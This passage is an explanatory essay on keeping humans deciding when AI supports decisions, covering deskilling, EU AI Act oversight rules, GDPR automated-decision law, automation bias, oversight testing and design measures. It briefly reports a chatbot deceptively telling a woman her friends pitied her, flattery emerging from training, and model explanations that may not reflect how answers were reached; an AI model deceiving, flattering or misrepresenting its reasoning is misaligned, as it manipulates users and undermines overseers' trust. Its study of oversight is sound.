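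The criterion also covers skills people value for their own sake. If a sailor who loves steering by the stars forgets how, her loss counts because she can no longer do something she values. Another sailor might forget the same skill and not mind, so whether a loss reduces agency depends partly on the person. Nobody can determine this from a test of ability alone.

Trainees are a harder case than experienced doctors, who have some idea of what they are giving up when they let a skill lapse. A trainee who never learned the skill can't easily tell whether she needs it, and probably didn't choose to go without it.

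### When the tool fails, changes or disappears

The most serious objection to the criterion is that it can make dependence look harmless until something goes wrong. The sailor who doesn't need to navigate by the stars today will need to if somebody jams the GPS signal in mid-ocean. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, the computer scientist Catherine Menon similarly warns that if a cyberattack took AI away from doctors who are used to it, they might perform worse than they did before they had it.

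The criterion can meet this objection if it covers situations that a person can reasonably expect, as well as her current one. How much the risk matters then depends on how often the tool fails and how bad a failure would be. Suppose AI raises adenoma detection from 50.7% to 54.9%, as in the American hospitals, and doctors' unaided rate falls by 6 points, as in Poland, to 44.7%. The AI would have to be unavailable for more than about 41% of examinations for the overall detection rate to fall below the original 50.7%. On these assumptions, dependence on AI benefits patients overall, though not those examined when the system is down.

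Average results are a poor guide when one failure could be disastrous. A hospital can postpone most colonoscopies until its software works again, but a ship in a storm can't wait for a satellite signal to return. Sailors on long voyages therefore have more reason to keep up older navigation skills, or at least to carry a second device that doesn't depend on satellites.

A tool that changes may be more dangerous than one that stops working, because the change is harder to notice. If a software update makes a program worse at recognising one kind of growth, only a doctor who can find such growths unaided is likely to notice. Dependence also gives power to whoever controls the tool. A hospital whose doctors can't work without a program is in a weak position if the supplier doubles the price.

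Not everyone needs every skill, since people can rely on one another. A patient doesn't have to read his own biopsy, and a hospital may need only a few pathologists who can grade one without AI, as long as they do enough unaided work to stay good at it. But if every hospital uses the same program and trains its pathologists with it from the start, eventually nobody may be able to tell when the program is wrong.

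## What the law means by human agency and how it protects it

Many laws on AI require a person to watch over the machine, and so assume that somebody can still tell when it is wrong. In Europe, an independent expert group developed this approach in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines are not binding, but the EU later turned several of their ideas into law. The first of their seven requirements, "human agency and oversight", covers fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight.

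The part on fundamental rights mainly concerns what developers do before they build a system. If the system could harm people's rights, they should assess the risk and ask whether they can reduce or justify it. The part on human agency says users should have the knowledge and tools to understand a system, challenge it where possible, and make better choices in line with their own goals.

Oversight can take several forms. A human "in the loop" can step into every decision, as when a doctor checks each ranking of treatments before a patient sees it. A human "on the loop" helps to design the system and monitors how it runs, as a hospital team might do by reviewing its results each month. A human "in command" decides whether and when to use the system. The expert group accepted that stepping into every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. A guide from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA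 (2025), repeats the group's advice that a system needs stricter checks and governance when people have less oversight of it.

### Agency in official texts and in philosophy

The guidelines' idea of agency is narrower than the philosophical one because it concerns users. When a doctor reads the AI ranking and the man with prostate cancer only hears the result, the doctor is the user. The guidelines still protect the man by treating the right not to face a fully automated decision as central to agency.

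The guidelines also demand more than the philosophical account of agency does. They require choices to be informed and warn against systems that influence people in ways they can't easily notice, which brings their idea of agency closer to autonomy. But apart from the warning about manipulation, they don't address how people came to have their goals, which was the hard part of authenticity.

The European Commission's guidance for EU-funded research, *Ethics by design and ethics of use approaches for artificial intelligence*, is closer to the philosophers' view of agency. It describes respect for human agency as letting people make their own decisions and carry out their own actions, and it includes autonomy, dignity and freedom under that heading.

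The World Health Organization made "protect autonomy" the first of six principles in its 2021 guidance on AI for health. Under this principle, humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions. The principle also covers privacy and valid consent. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and the programme found more cancers. That arrangement counts as full control only if control includes choosing to hand over a task, which is what being in command means. The phrase "full control" also does not specify which humans should have it, and a doctor who keeps control by ignoring the patient does not protect the patient's autonomy.

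Article 7 of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires states to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of an AI system. The Council of Europe is a human rights body separate from the EU. The convention's explanatory report describes autonomy as the capacity for self-determination, including the ability to choose without coercion, and adds that people should have control over how AI affects their lives. Unlike the guidelines, the convention is a treaty, but it binds only states that ratify it. It gives a patient no rights against a hospital unless national law provides them.

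### The ban on manipulative systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns these principles into duties. Article 5 bans certain practices, including some kinds of manipulation. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the bans protect individual autonomy and aim to stop AI systems from reducing people to tools for someone else's ends.

The ban on manipulation applies only if several conditions are all met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Their purpose or effect must be to materially distort a person's behaviour by impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

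A chatbot told a woman, without evidence, that her friends pitied her for staying with her husband. The remark was deceptive and may well have impaired her judgement. For the ban to apply, a regulator would also have to show that she would otherwise have stayed, and that leaving was likely to harm her or someone else significantly. If the marriage was miserable, the regulator probably could not show significant harm, and the ban does not cover a loss of agency by itself.

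The ban is harder to apply to accidental flattery. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. The wording quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* supports this, since either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour is enough. This is closer to Klenk's view of manipulation than to accounts that require intent. However, the word "purposefully" comes before "manipulative" in the text, so a company could argue that flattery that emerged from training was not purposeful. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

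### What an overseer must be able to do

The Act's main rules on oversight cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that comes under Annex I and already needs a safety assessment, as many medical devices do. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

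Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires it to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. For a pathologist overseeing a program that grades biopsies, this would mean being able to:

- understand what the program does well and badly, and notice when it starts to behave oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
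- interpret its output correctly, for example by knowing what a score of 82 stands for;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its grade, in any particular case;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

The provider owes all of this only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a lot to interpretation.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would wrongly confirm one false match in ten, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly confirm only one in a hundred. The real gain is probably smaller, because both have seen the same suggestion and perhaps the same blurred picture. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it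 is disproportionate under EU or national law.

A stop button is of little use if the person overseeing the system is afraid to press it, so the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out duties for the deployer, the hospital, employer or public body that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system, stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

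"Authority" may be the most useful word in Article 26. The Polish job-centre clerks had the formal power to change a jobseeker's category, but reportedly feared their supervisors. An employer who lets staff override a system and then penalises them for doing so has arguably not given them authority in the article's sense. No court has decided this, since the article does not yet apply.

Another duty, on AI literacy, already applies but was weakened in July 2026. Before then, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to help staff develop that knowledge and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains.

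### Notice and explanation for the affected person

Articles 14 and 26 mostly equip the decision-maker, but the affected person also gets two direct protections. Under Article 26, deployers must tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person may ask for an explanation of a decision based on such a system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must then give a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

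Suppose a public authority uses AI to help decide whether a woman qualifies for home care, and refuses her. The authority should tell her more than that a computer contributed to the assessment. It should explain, for example, that the program rated her mobility as good and that the official gave this rating great weight. She could then challenge the refusal by pointing out that the rating was based on a record from before her fall. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

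Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. EU privacy law gives that right for fully automated decisions, so Article 86 mainly extends it to decisions that a person makes with AI's help. Most disputes about real authority concern these decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, nevertheless expects the article to have limited practical effect, because it is secondary to the privacy right and covers only high-risk systems.

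The gap is more basic for patients, because the notice and the explanation cover only Annex III. That annex includes some health-related uses, such as emergency triage and eligibility for public health services, but a program that ranks cancer treatments would normally be high-risk under Annex I, as a medical device. The man with prostate cancer could therefore have no right under the AI Act to know that his doctor had used a ranking, or which treatment it put first, even if the doctor had every power in Article 14. He would have to rely on medical law and on his doctor's openness.

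### When the rules apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards and official guidance were late. Parliament adopted the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. They took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products such as medical devices.

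Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the amendments took machinery out of the high-risk regime, while medical devices remain in it. But the Commission can now limit the AI Act's requirements where product law already contains similar ones for AI, and the EU Council's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists medical devices among the sectors where this could happen. The oversight duties that hospitals face in 2028 may therefore not be exactly those in Article 14.

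The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore keep using a ranking program from 2027 indefinitely, as long as its design didn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

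The date from which Article 86 applies is unclear. The amendments postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and the right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and a right concerning high-risk systems is hard to exercise before those rules apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not mention Article 86 separately.

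### When a score is itself a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and protects the person affected by a decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by law, or has the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Decisions that use health data face tighter limits.

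The word "solely" appears to leave a loophole, because a bank could have an employee approve whatever the computer proposes and then say the employee made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it told her only in outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA also argued that only the bank had made a decision.

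The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. The bank made the final decision but could not explain the score. SCHUFA could explain it, but if the court accepted its claim that it had made no decision, the woman would have no way to get a real explanation.

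This test resembles Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority, since both concern who effectively settled the matter. The test depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, not on whether that reliance is wise, so a lender who rightly followed an excellent score would also meet it. That makes sense if the aim is to give the borrower somebody to argue with, but it means Article 22 does little to establish whether the human in the process exercised good judgement.

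Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, with trained overseers who understand automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. It is less clear whether the same reasoning covers a hospital whose doctors nearly always follow an AI ranking, because a patient can refuse the treatment, unlike a loan applicant, who cannot overrule the bank.

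In February 2025 the Court of Justice further clarified what people are entitled to learn about automated decisions. An Austrian woman had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough.

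Article 22 now gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, but this may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. The new text would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. This proposal was separate from the AI amendments that passed in 2026. The safeguards, including human intervention, would remain, but people would find it harder to object to automation itself.

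### The UK, California and the FDA

The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given organisations much more freedom to automate significant decisions that do not use sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

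Under the British law, a decision is based "solely" on automated processing if there is no *meaningful human involvement* in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful. An official who approves a file every second would surely not be meaningfully involved, but a child-welfare screener who has heard the caller, reads the records and often departs from the score surely would be. It is harder to judge the involvement of people who read each file conscientiously but nearly always agree with the program because they have no information that it lacks.

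California has a more specific law for health insurance. Since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may use AI, but it must not rely solely on data about groups of patients or replace the clinician's decision.

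California's ban on relying only on group data addresses a recurring complaint in the dispute over nH Predict, software an insurer used to compare each patient with millions of earlier ones. The ban would not have settled that dispute, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage plans. But federal officials told Medicare Advantage insurers in February 2024 that an algorithm's predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment. Neither rule stops an employer from penalizing staff who ask for more days of care.

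The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets several conditions that Congress set in 2016. Health professionals must be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it when they make decisions about a patient. The software must also be intended for professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption. It also must not analyse medical images, so mammography programs don't qualify either.

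This gives developers a reason to show how their programs reach their results. A program that ranks prostate treatments might avoid FDA review if it listed the studies behind each figure and the patient details it used, but probably not if it offered only a score. The FDA's guidance also treats urgent decisions as a poor fit for the exemption, because the clinician may not have time to review anything.

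In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this guidance. It had treated software that gave only one recommendation as a device, partly because people are more likely to accept a single answer uncritically. It now generally does not intend to enforce its requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This policy would not cover a program that recommended only surgery to the man with prostate cancer, because he has several reasonable options.

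The rules divide as follows between the person who decides and the person who lives with the result:

| Rule | Who benefits directly | What they get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone a manipulative system might influence | A ban, if significant harm is likely | Applies since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Decision-maker | The means to understand, override and stop the system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
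| AI Act, Article 26 | Both | Training and authority for one, notice for the other (Annex III only) | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | An explanation (Annex III only) | Unclear until December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Affected person | Limits on automation, and a human to appeal to | Applies since 2018; rewrite proposed |
| UK data law | Affected person | A human to appeal to, if none was meaningfully involved | Applies since February 2026 |
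| California insurance law | Affected person | A clinician's decision on their own case | Applies since January 2025 |
| FDA exemption | Decision-maker | A view of the basis for each recommendation | Law since 2016; guidance revised January 2026 |

Rules that equip the decision-maker are also meant to protect the affected person, but only indirectly. If a doctor never uses an override, the patient cannot use it instead. No rule in the table requires a system to rank options by the affected person's values. Even if a doctor could understand, monitor and stop a program that puts survival above everything else, Joseph, who minds the side effects more than most men do, would still receive a list in the wrong order for him.

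### Being aware of a bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They welcome the attention to psychology but doubt that the rule will achieve much as it stands, because it requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, and awareness does not remove the bias. The experiment with doctors in Pakistan gives this doubt some support, because planted errors lowered the doctors' scores despite their training.

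The duty also falls on the provider, when it should fall at least partly on the hospital or employer deploying the system. Tiredness, workload, time pressure and whether people must account for their decisions all affect automation bias, and the hospital or employer controls most of these. The provider controls the screen and the manual, so it may decide that a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a warning that changes nothing should not count, and that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. This is a plausible reading of the Act, but the text does not say so explicitly.

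The rule also addresses only excessive trust in a program. People sometimes trust a program too little, particularly after seeing it make a mistake, and the Act doesn't mention this. A cautious provider might design its system so that overseers reject too many outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU may have chosen to accept some human error to keep humans in charge of decisions. If so, the affected person often bears the consequences, because the rejected output may have been right.

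Enforcement is also difficult because it is rarely possible to tell from a single wrong decision that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had learned about the bias and check time stamps for signs that they were hardly reading.

Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision would have been. In an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, a hiring program invites four of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants to interview. The provider has promised that no group's rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate, but 30% is only 75% of 40%. The result is unfair by that standard, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law does not rest on a fixed percentage. We cannot tell from these numbers whether an overseer who approves the list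 is showing automation bias or sound judgement.

### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and compared what the policies required with the evidence on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform this oversight, and that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed tools seem safe to adopt. Instead of defending the tool, an agency can point to the official who checks each result, and that official takes the blame when the tool fails.

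Green wanted to shift the burden of proof to agencies without removing the officials. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all for that decision and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review this justification and evidence before the agency adopted the algorithm.

The more sweeping version of his claim has good replies. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did notice when their tool showed wrong scores, so oversight can work where people have evidence of their own. The AI Act also does not rely on oversight alone. High-risk systems must meet separate requirements on data, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with the risks that remain. Oversight also has purposes other than catching errors. A person refused a benefit may want somebody to hear them out, and an official can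 do that even if she is no better than the program at predicting who needs help.

Green's argument is stronger against exemptions than against Article 14. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, some systems in the Annex III areas are exempt from the high-risk rules if they only support a human's assessment and pose no significant risk. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support people can still sway them through automation bias. The FDA similarly exempts some software from review partly because a clinician can check it. In both cases, the tool gets less scrutiny because a human is involved, which is what Green feared.

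### How to test whether oversight works

Regulators need some way to tell effective oversight from a formality. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. This is easy to do, but a company could pass while its staff approved everything. Or researchers can run an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a while, and count how many of its errors they catch. This measures how effective the oversight is, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not hold for another workplace, or for the same one after a software update.

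Langer and colleagues warn that without clear standards, small firms may avoid AI because they can't tell whether they are complying, while others may defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible. They suggest combining the approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards companies follow should reflect current research, so that the requirements change as psychologists learn more. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on human oversight, and the delay to the high-risk rules gives them more time to finish it.

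AESIA's guide recommends a practical version of the experiment, in which high-risk systems include a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether users trust the system too much. The guide is not binding, but it shows that a regulator considers such tests feasible. In its insulin pump example, the errors would have to be confined to a simulation so that no patient received a wrong dose.

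Such a test needs a fair number of errors. If an overseer catches 16 out of 20, her true detection rate could be from about 56% to 94%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 160 out of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. An overseer who expects frequent errors may also pay more attention than usual. The test must also include correct outputs, or an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

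## Which designs keep the person deciding

A planted-error test can show that an overseer misses mistakes, but it doesn't help her catch them. Designers have tried to help by changing what the machine shows, when it shows it and what job the person has. These measures protect different parts of a decision, and most take extra time.

Buijsman and colleagues offer a framework for choosing among these designs. To protect competence, they would give the person a clear role, signal when the AI may be wrong, and have people practise without it. To protect authenticity, they would slow people down at points where they should reflect, and build systems that adapt to each user's values. Much of the framework is argument, and they say several parts still need evidence.

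### A task of one's own

Many systems have the person correct a machine that is already doing her task. People are bad at this because errors are hard to spot, and attention drifts when errors are rare. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which drivers who trusted a self-driving system more took longer to react. In another study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft of their report.

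Some researchers would rather have people do a whole task themselves. A car can stiffen the accelerator and nudge the steering wheel while the driver still drives, and drivers with this kind of help reacted as quickly as usual. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, a radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram separately, so the radiologist practised the full skill every time. This arrangement produces more false alarms than a single reader. If each reader wrongly flagged 3% of healthy women, and their errors were independent, 5.9% would get at least one false flag, and someone would have to review those flags before recalling anyone.

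A person's authority to decide also depends on what happens to her when she disagrees with the system. NarxCare, an American program, estimates how likely it is that a patient asking for opioids is addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises can be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences. No change to the program's interface could give a doctor real authority while she faces that risk.

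### Recording a view first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They asked 199 people to swap ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked. People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who got a recommendation and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs were also less helpful to people who don't enjoy thinking, who may need the help most.

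A later test with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer did not make them slower.

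Stubbornness of this kind can cancel out the benefit. The imperfect doctor in the earlier worked example switched to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI was right, kept her own in 90% of those where only she was right, and got 90 of 100 cases right overall. If recording her view first changed those figures to 50% and 100%, she would never give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but her score would fall to 89.

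*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that suggestions help doctors considerably if they arrive before the doctors have formed a hypothesis, and hardly at all afterwards. A doctor who commits to a judgment before seeing a suggestion may therefore lose some of the benefit of good advice.

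Once a hospital learns the true diagnoses, it can use the record to compare each doctor's first and final answers and calculate how often she was right to change her answer and how often she was right to keep it. These experiments did not measure this use of the record.

### Evidence or questions instead of a verdict

A program that grades biopsies could instead mark and describe the irregular glands and leave the grade to the pathologist. She would still have to judge the biopsy herself, which also keeps up her skill.

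Gajos and Mamykina (2022) compared such designs in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, again using decisions about food. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation chose better than people without help, but learned nothing they could use later. The result was the same when people made their own choice before seeing the advice. People who got the explanation without the recommendation both chose better and learned. This suggests that recording a view first may protect a single judgement but do little to build skills.

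An AI system can also ask questions, such as whether one cold winter is enough to show that the climate isn't warming. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive topics were logically sound. People spotted more of the flawed statements when the AI turned its explanation into a question than when it told them what was wrong.

These designs suit people who know enough to draw a conclusion. A patient who sees five marked glands but no grade learns nothing he can act on. Whoever selects the evidence or the questions can steer the answer, as an agenda-setter can. And if the machine's verdict is more accurate than the person's, hiding it can make decisions less accurate.

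### What explanations add

Buijsman and colleagues are wary of adding an explanation to the system's verdict, because tests of the popular explanation techniques found little or no benefit. People given explanations were no better at rejecting wrong outputs, accepting right ones, or predicting what the system would do with a new case.

Spitzer and colleagues tested explanations written by the language model GPT-4. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each in their own words, using a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan per case. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, with any mistakes left in.

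| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

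(The ranges in the last column cover cases where the accompanying explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.)

The step-by-step format did best, beating the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues think it helped radiologists notice mistakes in the model's reasoning. The last column supports this only in part. Radiologists who saw the reasoning resisted wrong diagnoses far better than those who saw a list, but no better than those who saw almost no explanation. Their advantage over that group seems to have come more from accepting correct diagnoses.

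Some of the 7.2 points also came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step gave it one more correct answer out of 20, which could account for up to 5 points. The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. But it made no significant difference in an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. That analysis left out the cases in which the format might have mattered, so it is inconclusive.

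The result for the list is more surprising, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. The list is meant to widen the options, but five diagnoses may look complete, so doctors may stop looking for a sixth. The three groups found the AI about equally helpful, so a hospital could not have picked the best format by asking its doctors.

Although GPT-4 is an old model, it scored higher alone than any group of radiologists did. A model's written explanation might not describe how it reached its answer. A doctor can check whether the reasoning fits the scan, but she shouldn't assume that this reasoning produced the diagnosis.

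### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

Buijsman and colleagues recommend designing for "defeaters", information that gives a person reason to doubt an output. One type is a warning that a case is unlike the training data. Software can measure how much a new image differs from the training images and alert the doctor if the difference is too large, as it might be when a program trained on adults is given an image of a child's wrist. Another type is a relevant fact that the system can't take into account. For example, NarxCare can count painkillers that somebody bought for a pet, so a second program could point out prescriptions written by vets.

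A warning prompts a person to stop and think, so it protects judgement without slowing down every case. But it may catch only a small share of errors. Suppose an AI system displays a warning on slides unlike its training data, which make up 5 in every 100, and is wrong about 30% of those and 8% of the others. It will make about 9.1 errors per 100 slides, and only 1.5 of them will come with a warning. A pathologist who is reassured when no warning appears could do worse than one who never had warnings at all.

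Studies of how AI systems express doubt give some indirect support. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The experiment did not test warnings about unfamiliar cases, and Buijsman and colleagues say that evidence on defeaters is still lacking. People would also learn to ignore the warnings if false alarms were frequent.

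### Values before rankings

A system can ask a person what matters to her before it shows her anything. Joseph would enter his points before he saw a ranking, as value-flexible design requires. Asking first protects the values behind a decision, and the review of decision aids gave this approach some support.

The order matters because people often don't notice when a machine has influenced them. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant secretly biased towards one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she can become aware of it. If she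 writes down her view beforehand, she can compare her later views with it.

Stated priorities can also be wrong. Many people work out what they want only while comparing real options, so a form that requires exact points may record a preference they don't have. If the system stores the answers, it may keep applying priorities the person has given up, so she needs to see them and be able to change them each time they are used.

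### Pauses before consequential steps

Designers call a deliberate obstacle "positive friction" if it makes people reflect. A system might require a second confirmation, or hold a surgical referral for a few days. This gives the person time to notice if she is acting from fear or haste, while she keeps the authority to act.

The main design problem is where to put the pauses, since people who face too many start approving everything, as users of AI agents do. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that people can hand over routine, low-risk tasks almost completely if they can undo the result, while decisions about health and other high-stakes matters may need an explanation, consent or another person's involvement. The rule is sensible, but they offer no experiment to support it. Buijsman and colleagues call friction promising but also ask for more research on whether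 it makes people reflect.

### Regular practice without AI

Pilots, doctors and financial controllers already have to refresh their skills. Buijsman and colleagues propose that people who share a high-risk task with a machine also work regularly without AI. They knew of no results on whether such training works.

Research on pilots hints at which skills to practise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand mostly well, though they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. For doctors, this suggests practising diagnosis and treatment choices more than the use of instruments.

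Some patients will be worse off if a doctor practises on them without AI. Suppose colonoscopy software raises adenoma detection by about 4 percentage points, as it seemed to in the American veterans' hospitals, and doctors switch it off for one examination in ten. In about 4 of every 1,000 patients, doctors will then miss an adenoma that the software would have helped them find. Practising on old cases with known answers avoids this problem and gives the doctor immediate feedback, although searching a recording is different from steering a camera.

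### What AI companies ask of their models

A hospital can build these measures into its own software, but somebody using a chatbot at home depends on how its maker trained it. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* and press coverage, these are human agency, faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

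Several of its examples resemble the measures above. When a model compares job offers, it may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows this assumption and lets her correct it (Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026)). Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an agent with permission to pay a supplier's regular bills of up to $5,000. The agent should still stop and ask if the supplier's bank details have changed, a common sign of fraud.

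The Spec also covers requests that people might regret. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can say she may regret it, but must not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as her decision. The same distinction applies to a P4's prediction and a patient's choice.

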